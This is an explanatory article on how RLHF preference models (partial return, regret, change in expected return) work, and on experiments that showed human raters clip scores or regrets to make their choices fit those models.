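# Displaying reward, regret and outcome information to raters comparing agent trajectories

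## What raters see when they compare clips, and what could be added

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. In one common form, a person, called the rater, watches two short clips of the agent and says which is better. Research papers call these clips trajectory segments. From many such choices, a learning algorithm infers a reward function, a rule that gives each of the agent's actions a number. The agent then practises to earn as much of that reward as it can.

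To infer rewards from raters' choices, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. It might assume that they pick the clip with more reward, or the one with fewer mistakes. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, and the agent may learn to pursue something nobody wanted. One remedy is to find a better description of how people choose. Another is to show raters extra information, such as each clip's total reward or the reward lost to its mistakes, so that their choices fit the assumption more closely. The main study of this second remedy is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026).

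### The usual screen

Raters usually see little besides the clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and many later researchers have built on its set-up. Contractors read a sentence or two about the task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. They could answer left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". A short guide explained good and bad behaviour for each task. For one hopping robot, moving right came first and height broke ties. The instructions asked for the clip "in which better things happen" and told raters to judge only what they saw. For the Atari games, the instructions also told them to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, even if one agent had more lives left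 or had reached a later level.

Atari games display the score on the screen. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score area in all seven games because they were concerned about the learning algorithm, which could have trivially inferred the reward from it, and not about the raters. Later researchers would instead print this kind of figure beside the picture.

A clip of a second or two leaves out a lot. The agent trained on human choices never got past the first level of Q\*bert, and Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might confuse people. Their clips ran to 25 steps in Atari and between 15 and 60 in the robot tasks. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), in which people rated single clips after similar guidance on good and bad behaviour, set the limit at 200 steps because 50 were too few to judge by. Showing more of the recording can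 help raters, but much longer clips tend to be harder for the learning methods.

Raters do not always judge a clip only by what it shows. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that raters also weigh what they expect to happen next. They cite the 2017 robot experiments, in which the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before high reward. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the remark in the 2017 paper is about runs with 1,400 labels generated by a script that compared true reward totals, not by people. Better evidence comes from the racing game Enduro, where human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, even before the pass happened.

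### From choices to a reward function

In state $s$, an agent takes an action $a$ and moves to a next state $s'$. The task's dynamics determine the next state, sometimes partly by chance. The reward function $r$ assigns each step a number, $r(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best policy collects the most reward on average. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones in everything below. A clip $\sigma$ is a run of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_n$.

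A preference model is a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one clip to another, given a reward function. The usual recipe is to compute some statistic $f$ for each clip and put the difference through the logistic function:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)}+e^{f(\sigma_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(\sigma_1)-f(\sigma_2))}}$$

Equal statistics give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

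Fitting runs this formula backwards. The algorithm knows the choices and searches for the reward function that makes them most probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)}\Big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2\mid\hat r)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma_2\succ\sigma_1\mid\hat r)\Big]$$

The pair $\mu$ records the answer as (1, 0) if the rater chose the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. "Can't tell" answers are excluded. For each choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the clip the rater chose. This loss is 0.69 when the formula gives each clip a probability of 0.5, close to zero when it gives the chosen clip a probability near 1, and large when it gives that clip a probability near 0. The learned reward is the function $\hat r$ with the lowest total loss.

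Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the differences between clips ten times larger, so the predicted choices become nearly certain. The scale of the rewards therefore also determines how noisy the preference model assumes raters are. At the extreme, the model has no noise, and the clip with the better statistic always wins. Real raters make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random.

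### What to put in the formula

Everything now depends on $f$. The common choice, and the one in the 2017 paper, is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip:

$$\Sigma_\sigma r=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Partial return, the sum of the rewards in a clip, ignores where the clip starts and ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash, so the sum is 0. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape, which has a negative reward, so partial return ranks this clip below the first.

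What the sum lacks is a measure of how good it is to be somewhere. That is the state value, the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onward under a stated policy:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big]$$

Write $V^*$ for the value under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the best policy after that. The gap between the two is what the action gave up. Regret adds up these gaps over the clip:

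$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0, and any mistake makes the regret positive. Less regret is better, so the regret model puts negated regret into the logistic formula.

The remaining statistic, the change in expected return, compares the agent's prospects before and after the clip:

$$\Delta(\sigma)=\Sigma_\sigma r+V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0)$$

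In a deterministic environment, the change in expected return is negated regret. There, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals the reward for the step plus the value of the next state. Substituting this into the regret sum cancels all the values in the middle of the clip, so the regret is $V^*(s_0)-\Sigma_\sigma r-V^*(s_n)$. When outcomes are random, the two measures can differ. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a large positive change in expected return, but their regret is still positive because buying the ticket was a bad decision at the time.

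All of this assumes that $V^*$ is correct, and raters may hold other views of the future. Marklund and Van Roy therefore define the bootstrapped return as the partial return plus an end-state value based on the rater's own beliefs, right or wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a version of the same model. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. A rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back in on the right, will favour a clip in which it heads left. This rater has the right goal but is mistaken about the grid. If raters normally rely on their own beliefs about the future, then displaying a value on the screen gives them someone else's estimate.

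### Two clips, worked through

A preference model's conformance is how well it predicts people's choices, given the reward function they have in mind. Researchers ordinarily can't measure it because they can't observe a rater's reward function. Experimenters get around this by teaching raters a reward function and hiding it from the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues used a small delivery game in which a van drives around a grid of 100 cells. Raters learned the reward function as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves before they judged any clips.

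Clips A and B are invented, but they use the rewards from that game. Each move gives −1. A coin gives +1 and stays in place, so the van can collect it again. The move onto the goal gives +50 instead of −1. The van starts five moves from the goal, with no coins on the way. The highest total it can get is four moves at −1 plus one at +50, so the start state has a value of 46.

In clip A, the van makes three moves straight toward the goal, for a partial return of −3. The van ends two moves from the goal, where the value is −1 + 50 = 49, so the clip's regret is 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0.

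In clip B, the van drives two cells away from the goal and one back, over a coin on each move. Each coin cancels the penalty for the move, so the partial return is 0. The van ends six moves from the goal, where the value is 45. Its regret is 46 − (0 + 45) = 1.

Clip A trails by 3 in partial return, so under that model a rater picks A with probability 0.05. In regret A leads by 1, which gives 0.73. (The change in expected return, 0 against −1, gives 0.73 as well, since nothing in the game happens by chance.)

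Suppose the rater picks A, as plenty of people would. That choice adds 0.31 to the loss under the regret model and 3.05 under the partial-return model. With the partial-return model, the algorithm will adjust the rewards for moves and coins to reduce that loss. Both clips contain three moves and only B contains coins, so A can have the higher summed reward only if the reward for a coin is negative. The wrong preference model therefore treats a sensible choice, by a rater who knew exactly what coins were worth, as evidence that coins are bad, although other choices in the data may push the coin's reward back up.

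### What each display needs

To help the rater, a designer could display any of these quantities beside the clips. They differ a good deal in what the designer has to know beforehand.

| Display | Beside clip A | Beside clip B | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | score −3 | score 0 | the reward function |
| State values | start 46, end 49 | start 46, end 45 | the reward function, the dynamics and a policy |
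| Regret | best possible score from start 46; best possible score given your moves 46; opportunity cost 0 | best possible score from start 46; best possible score given your moves 45; opportunity cost 1 | the reward function, the dynamics and the best policy |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −1 | the reward function, the dynamics and the best policy |
| Start and end states | from five moves away to two | from five moves away to six | a recording |
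| What happened next | reaches the goal two moves later | reaches the goal six moves later | a longer recording, or a simulator |

The wording in the summed-reward and regret rows comes from the screens of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who wanted to avoid jargon. Their summed-reward screen also broke the score down into its parts, which for clip B would be −3 for the moves and +3 for the coins. The opportunity cost is the first figure on the regret screen minus the second. If the game involved chance, that subtraction would give the negated change in expected return instead of regret, and good luck in a clip would look like good decisions.

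Summed reward is the easiest numerical display to produce, because anyone with the reward function and the recording can calculate it without understanding the task. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) printed it above pairs of robot animations as a "soft reference".

To show state values, the designer has to know much more: where each action leads, how the agent will behave from then on, and, for $V^*$, the solution to the task. The choice of policy can also change the value. Under the best policy, clip B's end state is worth 45, but if the van keeps circling its coins, at a net 0 per move, the same state is worth 0 under the van's own policy. A label that reads only "value of this position" doesn't show which policy was used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the returns and regrets on their screens privileged information, because a real rating interface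 would have no access to the reward function that produces them.

The options in the last two rows of the table need no reward function. They show the rater more of what happens, and the rater decides how much better it is to be two moves from the goal than six. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did something similar for chatbot advice. A language model simulated what happened after a customer followed the advice, and the evaluator judged the advice in light of the simulated outcome. A simulator still needs a rule for what the agent or customer does next, so this approach still requires choosing a policy.

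The two groups are less distinct than they look in the table. Without the reward values for each move and coin, the summed-reward display would show only "three moves, three coins", a plain record that anyone could produce. But the choice to count coins rather than, say, left turns already reflects an opinion about what matters.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of using the display to steer raters' choices goes back to Knox and colleagues, though their 2022 work mainly aimed to describe how people choose. They collected 1,812 choices from 50 raters who saw the clips with no figures beside them. The partial-return model had a mean loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, where guessing gives 0.69. The regret model fit better but still left much of human choice unexplained. They also preferred regret for a theoretical reason. They had proved that ideal choices based on regret always contain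 enough information to recover the best policies, while choices based on partial return may not.

If one rule would make people's choices more useful, perhaps people could be encouraged to follow it more closely. Knox and colleagues raise this idea in a discussion of lottery tickets. Under the regret model, raters favor a good decision even when a bad one got lucky, but the researchers were not sure that people do this. People might judge the decision or the outcome, and "we suspect humans are capable of expressing either type of preference," they wrote. They thought that training or the rating interface could influence which type people express. In their conclusion, they proposed interfaces that "nudge humans" toward the regret model or another model with attractive properties. In an appendix, they call the influence of training and interface a particularly rich direction for further study.

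Knox and colleagues could not test this suspicion with their own data. Nothing in the delivery game happened by chance, so regret and the change in expected return were the same number with opposite signs, and they could not tell a rater who judged decisions from one who judged where the van ended up. Their paper was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. By January 2025, four of its six authors had released a preprint on the experiments they had called for. In these experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how raters turn their reward function into a choice, without changing the reward function itself.

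## What each kind of display should change in theory

Assuming that a rater always picks the clip with the better displayed figure makes it possible to work out, before running an experiment, what information each display would give the learning algorithm. Real raters follow the figures less consistently. For many pairs of clips, the assumed rater would make the same choice whichever figure was displayed.

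### Pairs that can test a display

Suppose two clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and nothing happens by chance. The agent earns nothing after the end, so both end states have a value of 0. Each clip's regret is then the value of the shared start state minus the clip's partial return, so the clip with more reward has less regret by the same amount. Knox and colleagues note that the regret model reduces to the partial-return model in this special case.

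Most clips stop partway through a task. As long as nothing happens by chance, the regrets of any two clips are related by

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)=\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1}r-\Sigma_{\sigma_2}r\big)+\big(g_1-g_2\big)$$

where $g=V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0)$ is the improvement in the agent's position during the clip. A rater who follows the score looks only at the difference in summed reward, while a rater who follows regret also takes the improvement into account. They pick different clips when the clip with the lower score more than makes up for it in position, as in the earlier example, where clip B led by 3 in score and clip A by 4 in position. If the clips share both a start state and an end state, the improvements cancel and the two raters agree again.

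A score display can show a tie where a regret display shows a difference. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips from a task where each move scores −1. In one, the agent makes two moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes two bad moves. Both clips score −2, but only the bad moves have any regret. In chess, Go or football, where the reward stays the same until the end of the game, a score display would show a tie for almost every pair of clips, even when their regret differs.

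Pairs are most useful for testing whether a display works when score and regret favour different clips, or when one of them is tied. If one clip has both the higher score and the lower regret, a rater who sees the scores and picks that clip may be following either rule or ignoring the display. Such pairs can still help a little, because the two models may predict different rates of error even when they favour the same clip, but detecting this takes many more choices. For their display experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the 2022 study's method of choosing pairs, which covered a range of behaviour and included pairs that distinguish return from regret.

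### What exact choices can reveal

Even if a rater follows a display perfectly, their choices may not give the algorithm the information it needs. Knox and colleagues study this problem through identifiability. Suppose the algorithm receives unlimited choices between all possible clips of a given length, all generated by a preference model. The model is identifiable if every reward function that best fits these choices has the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the rewards themselves differ.

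Their main example has one decision. The safe action earns 0. The risky action is a fair gamble that either loses 10 or wins a prize, and then the task ends. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. Only three clips are possible:

| Clip | Score | Regret if the prize is 11 | Regret if the prize is 9 |
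|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble, won | 11 or 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gamble, lost | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |

A rater who follows the score exactly ranks the won gamble first, the safe action second and the lost gamble last, whether the prize is 11 or 9. The algorithm therefore cannot learn whether to gamble, however many of these choices it is given. A rater who follows regret prefers the gamble, won or lost, when the prize is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, so the algorithm can learn the best action from this rater's choices.

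The change in expected return doesn't help here. With a prize of 11, it is 10.5 for the won gamble, −0.5 for the safe action and −10.5 for the lost gamble. With a prize of 9, it is 9, 0 and −10, so the order is the same. A display that found the opportunity cost by subtraction, as in the delivery game, would therefore lose the advantage of regret in a task with chance.

The proof that regret works in general starts from the fact that regret can't fall below 0, and a clip reaches 0 only if every action in it is a best action. The most preferred clips are therefore exactly those made of best actions. Since the data include every possible clip, the algorithm can identify the best actions in every state, and these determine the best policies. The proof holds whether raters always pick the lower-regret clip or only do so more than half the time, but it assumes that the regrets are correct.

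The score can also mislead in tasks without chance. Knox and colleagues build one in which the agent can exit immediately with a large penalty or take a longer way out. Suppose the immediate exit has a penalty of 10 and the longer way takes two moves. If each move has a penalty of 4, the longer way totals 8 and is better. If each move has a penalty of 6, it totals 12 and is worse. But a rater who sees one-step clips compares single moves, and a single move has a smaller penalty than the exit in both cases. Longer clips would fix this example, but for any fixed clip length, Knox and colleagues can construct a task with a longer detour that causes the same problem.

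Partial return has another weakness, which remains even when raters make mistakes. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the score of every $n$-step clip by $cn$, so the difference in score between clips of equal length stays the same, as does the probability of each choice. But the best policy can change. In the delivery game, adding 2 to every reward turns an ordinary move from −1 into +1, so the van would do best to drive around forever and never reach the goal. Score-based choices between clips of equal length can't distinguish this reward function from the true one, but regret-based choices can, because a shift that changes the best actions also changes the regrets.

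The constant does no harm when every run has the same length, which may be partly why researchers often fix the length of tasks. Another remedy is to include clips that end early, so that the constant adds more to one clip than to the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected such pairs in a second batch, where one clip had three actions and the other reached an end state sooner. Making raters follow the score more faithfully would not help, because the problem would remain even if they followed it perfectly.

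### Mistakes that carry information

In the gambling example, a rater who follows the score exactly picks the higher-scoring trajectory 100% of the time, so the choices don't show whether the prize is larger than the loss. A rater who makes mistakes could reveal more. With the rewards divided by ten, the loss is 1 and the prize is 1.1 or 0.9. A rater who chooses by the logistic formula then prefers the safe action to the lost gamble 73.1% of the time. The same rater prefers the won gamble to the safe action 75.0% of the time if the prize is 1.1, but only 71.1% if it is 0.9. The algorithm can compare these frequencies to tell whether the prize is larger than the loss.

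Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They show that unlimited comparisons with logistic noise determine the reward of every step that can occur, provided the comparisons cover all possible clips, including empty clips and clips of different lengths. Without noise, comparisons reveal only the order of the clips. In some tasks this order fixes the rewards up to a change of scale, but in others it fixes little more than the ranking of the individual rewards. They conclude that noiseless comparisons are not always enough to find the best policy in tasks where outcomes depend on chance.

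This suggests that score displays could make raters' choices fit the partial-return model better but contain less information about how large the rewards are. This inference appears in neither paper. Raters without a display have to judge by eye, so they presumably make more mistakes when two clips are close in reward. The algorithm can learn something about the size of the gap from those mistakes. With exact scores displayed, comparing 3 with 0 is as easy as comparing 50 with 0. The remaining mistakes would mostly be slips of attention, which are about as likely for large gaps as for small ones.

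How much this matters in practice is unclear. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data. Real mistakes may not follow the logistic formula closely enough for an algorithm to use them to measure rewards, and a few thousand choices may be too few to estimate the frequencies accurately. In that case, an exact display would remove little information that the algorithm could have used. A regret display carries less risk of removing useful information because regret-based choices identify the best policies without any noise.

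### When good decisions end badly

The best decision leads to the best result unless chance is involved, in which case showing results and showing decision quality can push the same rater in opposite directions. When the gamble's prize is 9, a rater who sees what each clip earned will pick the won gamble over the safe action, 9 to 0. If the display shows regret instead, the rater will pick the safe action, because the gamble was a mistake that happened to win. When the prize is 11, a rater who follows regret will even prefer a gamble that lost 10 to the safe action, because gambling was the right decision.

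Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of the delivery game that has tunnels. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one chosen at random, and one of the tunnels has a sheep on top, which carries a penalty of 50 and ends the game. In one clip the van gets the better outcome through luck, and in the other it makes the better decisions. The change-in-expected-return model ranks the first clip higher, while the regret model ranks the second higher.

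A regret display turns a comparison of two recordings into a comparison of gambles, because the figure shown for each action is an average over everything that could have happened. This is why regret identifies the best action in a gamble, which Knox and colleagues explain with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. A person's ranking of outcomes shows which they prefer but not by how much, so we need their ranking of gambles to learn which risks they consider worth taking.

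Skalse and colleagues show that the values $Q^*(s,a)$ stay the same if reward moves from one possible result of an action to another, as long as the average for the action is unchanged. They add that the same is true of anything computed from $Q^*$, which includes regret. In the gambling example with the prize of 11, an algorithm that learned only from regret-based choices might conclude that winning and losing are both worth 0.5. That is good enough while the odds are even. If the chance of winning fell to one in five, the gamble would be worth −5.8, but the learned reward would still value it at 0.5 and the agent would keep gambling.

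The algorithm would have learned from score-based choices that winning is better than losing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the same point about lottery tickets. They suggest collecting separate sets of choices for different preference models and letting an algorithm learn from all of them. For displays, this would mean showing some raters the results and others the regrets, and recording which figures each rater saw.

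### Matching the display to the learning algorithm

A display changes the raters' rule, so the algorithm has to assume the new rule. Marklund and Van Roy work out what happens when it assumes a different one. They compare choices based on partial return, on negated regret and on bootstrapped return, which includes the rater's own estimate of what follows the clip. For each, they ask whether an algorithm with unlimited data would learn a reward function that matches what the rater wants:

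| Rule the rater follows | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, correct view of how the task works | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, mistaken view of how the task works | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Their setting is more favorable to partial return than the proofs of Knox and colleagues, since the algorithm can learn from noisy choices and clips of many lengths. A mismatch between the displayed score and the preference model can still do real damage. In one example, an agent in a good state gets a small negative reward for staying and zero for leaving, but leaving leads to a bad state where every action gives a reward of −1. A rater who sees one-step clips and follows the score will prefer leaving. If the algorithm assumes this preference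 reflects regret, it will learn that leaving is the better decision and send the agent into the bad state. A team that displays scores and fits a regret model could therefore get worse results than if it had displayed nothing.

The reverse mismatch is more common, since most algorithms assume partial return while raters may well think ahead. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a state the rater values at 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state the rater values at −1. The rater picks the first because its total is 1, compared with −0.5 for the second. If pairs like this come up often enough, an algorithm that assumes partial return will learn that the first action has the higher reward. Marklund and Van Roy point out that this can happen even if the rater's values are correct. Displaying accurate state values could therefore make the learned reward worse if the algorithm doesn't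 account for them.

Marklund and Van Roy's own remedy is to have the algorithm estimate the rater's expectations along with the rewards. They tested it with two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side. The two made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices between three-step clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a lot for such a small grid. Learning was slower when the raters' estimates of the future were larger relative to the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancel. Choosing pairs with a shared end state therefore removes the influence of raters' expectations without displaying any figures.

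### Who acts after the clip ends

A displayed state value depends on how the agent acts from that state onward, and $V^*$ assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, which may be a poor description of the agent in training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate the problem with a car that can take a short route along the edge of a cliff or a long one well away from it. The short route is better for a perfect driver, so a regret display based on $V^*$ would favour it. But if the trained car can't quite copy what it saw, or drives badly afterwards, it may go over the edge.

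One proposed preference model assumes that raters judge each action by how well they believe the agent will act afterwards. It uses the regret model's formula but replaces $V^*$ and $Q^*$ with the values of an imagined policy. Under this proposal, the ideal belief is the one that produces the choices that lead to the best trained agent. If the agent can learn any policy and the choices are unlimited and free of noise, the ideal belief is that the agent will act perfectly. Otherwise, believing that it will act less well may lead to a better trained agent.

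Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage that a wrong belief can do. The proof covers one-step clips, exact choices and a policy that can set its action in each state separately. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained agent's expected total falls short of the best achievable by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes each step's reward count a little less than the one before. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 1 reduces the total discounted reward by at most 10, which happens when the agent keeps returning to the state where the rater was wrong.

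A simulation tested this effect on a 7-by-7 grid with two cliff cells and one goal. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time, and the simulated raters assumed a fraction that could be right or wrong. When the agent acted randomly half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for raters who assumed a perfect agent. At 30% random actions, raters with the correct belief produced −3.70 and those who assumed a perfect agent produced −4.07, with overlapping error ranges. At 10%, assuming a perfect agent was clearly better, with 3.11 against 1.47 for the correct belief. On these figures, $V^*$ looks like a reasonable basis for a display unless the agent is very unreliable.

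Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real raters think about the agent's ability at all, using clips from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and both clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time. One showed faster driving that would be dangerous if done badly, such as overtaking, and the other showed more cautious driving, such as staying behind a slow car.

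Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and randomly removing a few more to balance the groups left 46 people in each. Each person's score was the average of the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The three groups differed (p = 0.033), and people who had seen the crash video chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if you pair every person in the crash group with every person in the good-driving group, the person from the crash group is the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person from the good-driving group. The control group did not differ significantly from either.

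The study moderately supports the idea that beliefs about the agent affect choices. But a crash video might also make people more nervous about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues tried to check this by asking participants, right after the video, which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 rated the answers for safety, and those from the crash group scored lower. This suggests that the video changed opinions of the car, but it may also have made people more cautious in general. The researchers also discarded a large part of their data. They did not train an agent on the human choices, so the study can't show whether better-informed raters produce a better driver.

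They advise telling raters about the agent's known limitations, or periodically showing them recordings of its current behaviour as they work. They warn that the recordings must be a fair sample. Someone could use the same screen to steer raters towards a preferred answer by hiding the agent's failures.

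## The experiment that showed raters returns and regrets

The theory of displays assumes that raters follow the figure on the screen. To find out how closely people do this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed one group of raters each clip's score and another group its regret, while a control group saw only the clips. They present the experiment as a proof of concept. The conditions favoured the displays in almost every way, since the game was small, the figures were correct and the raters had practised with them, but nobody told the raters to use the figures when choosing.

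### Choices made without any figures

The 2022 dataset of Knox and colleagues records how people chose in this game when they saw only the clips. The researchers collected answers from 143 people, dropped 58 who did badly on a quiz about the game, and dropped another 35 who had preferred a clip in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't. The remaining 50 people made the 1,812 choices, which covered 1,245 different pairs of clips.

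To compare preference models, Knox and colleagues split the choices into ten parts, set the scale of the rewards using nine, and measured the loss on the tenth. They repeated this until every part had served as the test. This gave losses of 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Both are high, because a model that always gave the rater's actual answer a probability of only 57% would also have a loss of about 0.57. "Same" answers account for some of this, because no formula can get below 0.69 on them.

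Knox and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the logistic formula. They took pairs with the same difference in score and checked whether raters still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. Only two score differences, −1 and −2, had enough varied data for the test. For both, the rank correlation was at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001), so raters considered the van's position as well as the score.

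A regret display therefore pushes people in a direction they already lean. A score display has to pull them away from a habit.

### The game and the people who played it

The delivery game's map adds brick, roadblocks, sheep and houses to the plain road and coins of the earlier example. Moving onto brick reduces the reward by 2 instead of 1, and a roadblock takes away another 1. Hitting a sheep subtracts 50, reaching the destination adds 50, and either one ends the game. If the van drives into a house or the edge of the map, it stays where it is and gets the penalty for the road surface under it again. From every cell, the best plan is to reach the destination.

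In the game, bad driving is easy to spot, but the best route is hard to find from most cells. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this typical of real tasks. It also makes raters' preferences harder to predict with the regret model, because raters who can't tell which route is best can't always prefer it.

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers had to be in the United States and have at least 100 completed studies and an approval rating of at least 99%. Each received $5, which was meant to equal $15 an hour based on the typical time in a pilot study. The researchers mistakenly didn't show the consent form and reported this to their ethics board, which let them use the data.

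Participants learned the rules and drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two ideas. During practice, all three groups saw four figures: the "score", the "best possible score from start", the "best possible score given your moves" and the "opportunity cost". The instructions explained opportunity cost as the least money a driver loses by taking their own route instead of the best one. The groups therefore had the same training and differed only in what they saw while judging clips. Because the control group had already met the idea of regret in training, its members were not quite ordinary raters.

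Each person then judged between 35 and 50 pairs, answering "Which shows better behavior?" for each one. Afterwards, they took a quiz worth up to 7 points, with questions such as whether driving onto brick is ever a good choice, to which the correct answer was yes. The researchers dropped anyone who scored below 4.5, a threshold they had picked by looking at a chart of the scores. They also dropped anyone who ever preferred a clip ending at a sheep to one that did not, and every participant saw at least one pair that tested this.

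### The three screens

The score group saw each clip's score and the rewards that made it up. The regret group saw the other three figures from practice, ending with the opportunity cost. The control group saw the same kind of animations with no figures.

If raters follow the information they see, the score group should choose clip B from the earlier example and the regret group should choose clip A.

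The wording of the question probably helped the regret display a little. "Better behavior" suggests driving more than money, and a van can drive well for three moves and still have a poor score. The researchers later switched to the more neutral "Which path do you prefer?" for their other experiments. But all three groups answered the same question, so the wording alone can't explain why their answers differed.

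### How far the choices moved

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured conformance in two ways. The first was the loss, calculated with the taught reward. For each group, they tried a list of reward scales and used the one with the lowest loss. They say the list runs up to about 1, but their printed formula stops at about 0.10. If 0.10 was the real limit, a 3-point lead would give the better clip only a 58% probability of being preferred, and the losses would make raters look less consistent than they were.

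For each display, the loss under the model it was meant to encourage was lower than in the control group. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test to check whether this difference was due to chance. The test compares the probabilities that the model gave to each group's choices, to see whether one group's tend to be higher. It doesn't require the groups to have judged the same pairs of trajectories, and in this experiment they hadn't. Its statistic, U, is the number of times a choice from one group has a higher probability than a choice from the other, across all possible pairings, with ties counting as half.

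Both differences were significant (p < 0.01), with U at 1,418,607 for the score display and 1,643,392.5 for the regret display. If the tests covered all the data, these U values imply that a random choice from the score group fitted the partial-return model better than a random control choice 69% of the time. The equivalent figure for the regret display and the regret model was 64%. With no effect, both would be 50%.

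The second measure was noiseless accuracy, the share of choices correctly predicted by a model that always picks the clip with the better statistic. It needs neither a scale nor the logistic formula.

| Preference model | Control group | Group that saw the model's figures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | +26.7 points |
| Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | +19.9 points |

For this measure the researchers used Fisher's exact test, which works on a table of four counts. In the score group, about 1,907 choices matched the partial-return model and 625 did not. In the control group, about 871 matched and 922 did not. The test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the display made no difference. That probability was less than one in a thousand for both displays.

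Both tests treat every choice as independent, although each person made dozens of them and someone who likes coins will like them on every pair. This makes the p-values too small, but it probably doesn't overturn the result. In the worst case, each person would match the model on every pair or on none, and so would count as a single observation. With 64 people in the score group, 65 in the regret group and 50 in the control group, the gap would then be about 3.0 standard errors for the score display and 2.3 for the regret display, still above the usual significance threshold of 2.

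Charts of the choices are consistent with this result. In the score group, the van's change in position influenced choices much less than in the control group. In the regret group, it influenced choices even when the difference in score was the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged these patterns by eye.

### The quarter of choices that did not match

Raters who were shown the scores still went against them about a quarter of the time. Part of this disagreement may come from how the researchers counted. When two clips have equal scores, a model that always follows the score predicts no preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain how they counted a rater who picked a side anyway, or one who answered "same" when the scores differed. In the loss, a "same" answer counts as half a choice for each clip. A plain count of matches needs a separate rule for these cases, and a strict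 one would count both answers as mismatches.

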